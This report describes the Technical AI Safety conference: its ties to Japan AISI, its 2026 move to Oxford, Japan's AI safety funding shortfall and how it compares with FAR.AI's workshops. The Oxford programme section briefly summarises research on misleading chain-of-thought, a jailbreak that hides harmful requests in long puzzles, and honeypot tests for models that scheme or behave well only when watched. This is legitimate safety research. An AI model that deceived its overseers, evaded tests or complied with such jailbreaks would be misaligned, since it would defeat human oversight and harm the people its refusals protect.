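AI Safety Tokyo made a slightly different claim in an earlier update, saying that its members had "attended several events with Japan AISI" and that this put the group in touch with important officials and regulators. Attending events together takes much less cooperation than running them together. The relationship may have grown between the two statements, or Rogers and Koskinen may have described similar events in different words.

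Rogers also credited the two Tokyo conferences with connecting new safety researchers in Japan to established ones in the West. He listed J-AISI first among the Japanese institutions, ahead of the University of Tokyo and RIKEN. If he is right, someone from J-AISI attended at least one of the conferences, but he did not say who, in which year, or whether anything came of the contact.

None of the named speakers in 2024 or 2025 came from J-AISI, and J-AISI is not listed as an organizer, partner or sponsor of either conference. A J-AISI speaker is still possible, because AI Safety Tokyo named only nine speakers for the first conference and the agenda for the second does not name the opening speaker. It is unlikely, though, because organizers who wanted a good reputation would surely have advertised a speaker from the government.

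J-AISI's report on the fiscal year from April 2025 to March 2026, which includes the date of the second conference, contains no evidence of a closer relationship. It does not mention TAIS, AI Safety Tokyo or Noeon. It lists talks and panels at events run by the business federation Keidanren, the AI Governance Association and others, and at symposiums on language models and quality management. The list gives only examples, so J-AISI staff could have attended TAIS as ordinary participants without being mentioned. Omitting a jointly organized conference would be more surprising, since the report includes a public meeting of about 100 people about the testing tool.

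Le Wagon, a coding school, rather than the TAIS organizers, ran a panel on AI safety at Google's startup campus in Tokyo on 10 September 2025 that included Hiromu Kitamura, a principal expert at J-AISI. The event page, Le Wagon Tokyo's *AI Safety*, does not mention AI Safety Tokyo or Noeon. The other speakers were Kenny Song of Citadel AI, which makes software for testing AI systems, and Hiroaki Hamada of Araya.

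The discussion, which Le Wagon summarized in *What does AI safety actually look like*, illustrates how much J-AISI's work differs from the research at TAIS. Kitamura described spending four months comparing Japan's AI guidelines for business with an American framework for managing risk. He also drew lessons from the Fukushima nuclear disaster, such as keeping human backups and not relying on a single system. Hamada described finding the artificial neurons responsible for traits such as honesty or narcissism in a model and adjusting them, work that would have fitted easily into the 2024 programme.

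Rogers thought contact with J-AISI was especially important because Japan was otherwise "very accelerationist", meaning eager to develop AI quickly. But J-AISI is part of that policy. The Cabinet Office's draft gives its purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, with safety as a means of earning trust. Officials who share this aim might welcome advice on technical safety, but they would be unlikely to support slowing development.

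J-AISI could also meet Western researchers without a volunteer group's help. It belongs to an international network of government institutes, which first met in November 2024 and has run several joint tests of AI models. On 29 October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on evaluating models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi the same day. An Anthropic researcher had spoken at the first TAIS, but nothing suggests that the conference contributed to the agreement. TAIS could still have introduced J-AISI staff to independent researchers and small non-profits, whom they would be less likely to meet through official channels.

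Japan AISI acknowledged that it struggled to recruit, partly because of limits on civil servants' pay, and that its many layers of government made it slow to respond. Koskinen had heard that many of its employees were too busy with routine work to think about the bigger picture. He believed that winning over Japan AISI or the Cabinet Office would take a lot of one-to-one networking, and nobody he knew wanted to do that as a volunteer.

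## The move to Oxford in 2026 and what remained in Tokyo

The third TAIS took place on 14 May 2026 at the Examination Schools on Oxford's High Street. Noeon Research and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) were the partners, and MATS, whose co-director had spoken at the first conference, sponsored it. The event page invited back everyone who had come in 2024 and 2025 but did not mention AI Safety Tokyo. The programme listed Blaine Rogers as an employee of Noeon.

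The conference was still free and open to people with no research experience. The venue had room for 300, including staff, speakers and poster presenters, and anyone could watch online. Attendees who registered agreed to let Noeon's British company share their names, employers and email addresses with sponsors unless they opted out. Such a list would have helped MATS recruit.

Noeon and AIGI planned to film the conference, and Noeon Research advertised a livestream on the events site Meetup, but they do not appear to have published recordings, an attendance figure or a report on the event. The limit of 300 shows that the organizers hoped for a much larger audience than in 2024, but not how many people came. Neither notice of the event mentions a conference in 2027.

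### The Oxford programme

The agenda had eight half-hour talks and two 45-minute panels. Two talks and one panel, nearly a third of the speaking time, were about policy, which was not among the six research areas in 2024. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI spoke on regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge discussed the prospects for cooperation on AI safety between China and the West. The policy panel covered recent developments in the United States, China and the European Union.

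All four members of that panel came from AIGI, the Oxford partner. AIGI (2025) listed Robert Trager as its director, Nicholas Caputo as a legal researcher, and Luise Eder and Miro Pluckebaum as new affiliates in its newsletter the previous autumn. Fazl Barez, the first speaker of the day, was a senior research fellow at AIGI. He had shared the poster prize in Tokyo two years earlier, so he may have helped connect Noeon with AIGI, though neither organization has said so.

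Barez's talk was titled "What does it mean to understand, in the age of AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He had recently worked on the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. In one paper, he and his colleagues argued that this text can mislead people about how a model reached its answer. In another, they buried harmful requests in long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving, and four leading models of 2025 complied 94% to 100% of the time.

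Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind spoke about testing models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Her method uses honeypots, situations where a model appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. A honeypot has to be realistic, because a model that recognizes the test may behave well only during it. The organizers had marked only her talk as not for broadcast.

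The afternoon talks covered branches of AI research with a longer history of safety work. Sara Bernardini of Oxford spoke on autonomous systems that take account of risk, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London on verifying that machine-learning systems are robust. Ordinary testing tries one input at a time, whereas verification aims to prove that no change within a stated range will alter the system's answer, for example that dimming a photograph up to some limit will not make the system misread a road sign. Oliver Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation closed the talks by asking whether methods from risk modelling and safety engineering could apply to people losing control of AI.

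Gary Marcus of New York University, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of large language models, gave a talk called "LLMs are not the way to alignment". He has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols, which is also Noeon's approach. He then joined Noeon's chief executive, Andrei Krutikov, on a panel about AI reasoning that Rogers moderated. The talk and panel are better evidence than anything in the two Tokyo programmes for the sceptical view that Noeon wanted the conference to promote the company. But two of the panel's four seats went to Krakovna and Barez, who study language models, which would be unlikely at a sales event.

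None of the eight speakers worked for a Japanese organization. Krutikov, whose company has its Japanese headquarters in Tokyo, came closest to representing Japan. No talk title included singular learning theory, artificial life or consciousness, three of the subjects AI Safety Tokyo had once given as reasons to hold a conference in Japan. Some researchers from Japan may have brought posters, which the organizers showed during lunch and the three coffee breaks.

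### Why the conference moved

Koskinen gave the only public explanation for the move, in his appeal for money for Japanese safety groups. He wrote that the move "cuts both ways" because the conference was good enough for Noeon to pitch it in Oxford, but Tokyo "didn't have the funded ecosystem to keep it". He presented this as an example of what Japan loses by not paying for AI safety work.

AI Safety Tokyo already had no real budget in 2024 and 2025, and the conference took place in Tokyo both times because Noeon backed it. A lack of local money therefore cannot fully explain the move, and what Noeon wanted or could afford must have changed. Noeon had helped organize every edition, so it could take the conference's name and contacts to another city, while AI Safety Tokyo could not have found another sponsor to replace it.

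A programme of this quality was probably cheaper to run in Oxford. Four of the eight speakers worked at universities in Oxford, Cambridge or London, and the policy panel came from the host institution. In 2024 Noeon had offered to pay to bring every accepted presenter to Tokyo. AIGI also had experience running events. Its workshop at a machine-learning conference in Vancouver in 2025 had received 80 submissions, more than three times as many as the first TAIS.

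Rogers's return to the UK in late 2024 may be another reason for the move, since a conference in Oxford would have been easier for him to organize than one in Tokyo. This is an inference that neither he nor Noeon has confirmed. But he had hosted the second Tokyo conference several months after his return, so living in the UK did not rule out a third one there.

### AI safety in Tokyo without TAIS

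Japan's AI safety community did not shrink when the conference left. Koskinen counted about 80 events related to AI safety in Japan over the previous year. He did not list them, but monthly seminars at AI Safety Tokyo and monthly panel talks at ALIGN would account for up to 24. His summary of the main groups, leaving out the government's J-AISI, shows how few people had paid work:

| Group | People | Funding | Main activities |
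|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical research, including work presented at the machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical and governance research |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly seminars, governance work, conferences |
| ALIGN | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks, outreach to researchers |
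| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | Public discussion of extreme risks |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | Half of one full-time job | Teaching ARENA, a technical safety curriculum |
| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none | Student groups, hackathons, translation |

Some people probably appear in more than one row, since members of a small community often belong to several groups. Even so, the field was much larger than the one Rogers had found in early 2023.

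Koskinen thought Japan was losing many of the people it attracted. He personally knew roughly a dozen people who had come from abroad, done independent safety research for six months, failed to find funding and left the field. He had spoken to about a third of the community, so he guessed the true number was two to four times higher.

People close to him had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications that year, but only very small ones, for venue fees, had succeeded. Winning a grant from a Western funder could take 50 to 200 hours of work. Some researchers did not know which funders existed, some had plans that were still too vague, and others could not legally or practically receive foreign grants because of visa, tax or banking rules.

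To address this, he proposed a Japanese non-profit that would apply for large foreign grants and divide the money among local groups. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. If they each apply once to the non-profit, which then applies to the five funders on their behalf, the total is 25. The non-profit would also give foreign funders a local organization that knew the applicants. Supporters were already preparing the paperwork, but they had no funding commitments.

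### How Koskinen reached $2.1 million

Koskinen put the shortfall for this community at about $2.1 million. He spent around 120 hours on finances and grant applications, and built a spreadsheet with estimates for each organization. He then added up the gaps between the budget each organization expected and the budget it would need for maximum impact in the 2027 fiscal year. The total excludes J-AISI. The money would raise the number of full-time jobs from 2.5 to 44.

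The total therefore depends on how ambitious each group's ideal budget is. Koskinen put the minimum needed to remove the groups' operational bottlenecks at $426,000, about a fifth of the total. He did not recommend funding only this minimum. He expected each dollar to achieve less at that level, partly because an organization's first few employees make each other more productive, and because the non-profit's overheads would take about 6% of the money instead of less than 2%.

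Even the larger figure, $2.1 million, may be too low to pay for the 41.5 extra jobs. It comes to about $51,000 per job, but Koskinen himself estimated that a mid-career researcher in Japan costs an employer $60,000 a year, with a $40,000 salary and another 50% for taxes, insurance and other costs. At that rate, the jobs alone would cost about $2.5 million. Junior staff, part-year contracts or existing budgets might make up the difference.

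He also calculated that an American employer would pay 1.8 to 2.3 times as much. This comparison is cautious in that it sets mid-career pay in Japan against entry-level pay in the United States. But his Japanese figure is an average for researchers, and good machine-learning engineers in Tokyo can earn more at technology companies. Koskinen described his numbers as the estimates of "an interested party" and published the spreadsheet so that others could correct it.

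### The case that Japan needs a strategy first

In August 2026 a research engineer at a Tokyo AI governance company replied in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*. The company was under contract with J-AISI and the Cabinet Office to work on an environment for evaluating frontier models. The engineer also taught the ARENA curriculum to more than 20 students in Tokyo and did research with Shiba AI, and so had firsthand knowledge of both the government and the volunteer groups.

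In the reply, the engineer accepted that money was part of the problem, but argued mainly that extra funding would achieve nothing in a country without a "field strategy", meaning a research speciality that suits the country and responds to the rapid spread of frontier models. Talented people could see from such a speciality what they could work on in Japan and what career they might have there. The engineer thought that without one, neither good salaries nor low living costs would persuade them to come.

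The main example was Singapore, which specialized in verification and independent testing of AI systems and published an updated list of its research priorities in July 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Hub had built a prototype for verifying AI systems, and a project that began there had audited a Chinese model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. In the Philippines, legislators drafting an AI law had invited members of Safe AI Philippines to advise them. Twice a year, South Korea's safety institute tested every model in a national competition. The engineer saw nothing comparable in Japan and criticized its officials for rigid research plans, slow bureaucracy and absence from international panels.

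One part of this is easy to check. At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, a panel on how governments approach AI safety had members from the South Korean and British institutes and the European Union's AI Office, but none from Japan. The argument about cause and effect is weaker. FAR.AI, the American non-profit whose chief executive had led a workshop at TAIS 2025, opened an office in Singapore, and the engineer counted this as a win for the country "causal or not". The post also gives no budgets for the Singaporean and Philippine groups, so a reader cannot tell whether their strategy attracted funding or funding gave them time to develop one.

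Most of the criticism was aimed at the government, while Koskinen was trying to pay volunteers, so both sides could be right. A funder might reasonably ask what Japan would do with $2.1 million that another country could not do better. Koskinen's main answers were that costs were lower in Japan and that many people wanted to live there. He preferred to spread the money over several kinds of work, and would cut research grants first if it ran short. The engineer, who was still drafting a plan, did not propose a speciality either.

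The Japanese specialities that AI Safety Tokyo had advertised in 2023 would not satisfy the engineer, who wanted one in technical AI governance. The engineer thought that ways of verifying AI systems in use mattered more to governments than sparse autoencoders and linear probes, both of which featured at the first TAIS.

### TAIS and the Alignment Workshops

The most ambitious of the four aims in 2024 was to create a "Schelling conference", the field's default meeting point. FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops are the obvious rival. In 2024 the two were similar in size, with 105 people at TAIS and 129 at the workshop in Vienna. By 2026 FAR.AI's workshops were considerably larger. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports more than 200 attendees in March, and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports nearly 200 in July.

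FAR.AI also holds events more often than TAIS. Its *Events* page lists a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, which with London and Seoul makes three in just over seven months. TAIS held its three conferences over 25 months. FAR.AI timed the San Diego and Seoul workshops to coincide with NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, when many researchers would be in town anyway. TAIS was not timed around a larger conference, and its length changed from two days to five hours to one day. That makes it harder for people to plan on meeting there.

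Neither organizer's event pages include budgets, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to money. FAR.AI does have a staff and regularly runs other events, including policy conferences scheduled for Brussels and Washington in 2027. It published a detailed summary and put recordings online within about three weeks of each of the London and Seoul workshops.

Some speakers appeared at both TAIS and FAR.AI's workshops. Krakovna had presented her honeypot method in London ten weeks before she spoke about it in Oxford, and Trager also appeared at both events. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, who spoke at the first TAIS, launched Resolution at the Seoul workshop, a new organization that aims to give automated safety research a firmer theoretical basis. This suggests that FAR.AI's workshops are much closer than TAIS to being the field's regular meeting point.

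These workshops are also harder to get into than TAIS. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim credited the friendly atmosphere in London partly to its selectivity, since everyone there "had already passed a certain bar". FAR.AI's event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, says the Seoul workshop was off the record unless speakers chose otherwise. TAIS registered people on a first-come, first-served basis and let anyone watch most of the day online. This made it easier for newcomers to join, although it was a less suitable place to find the whole field gathered.
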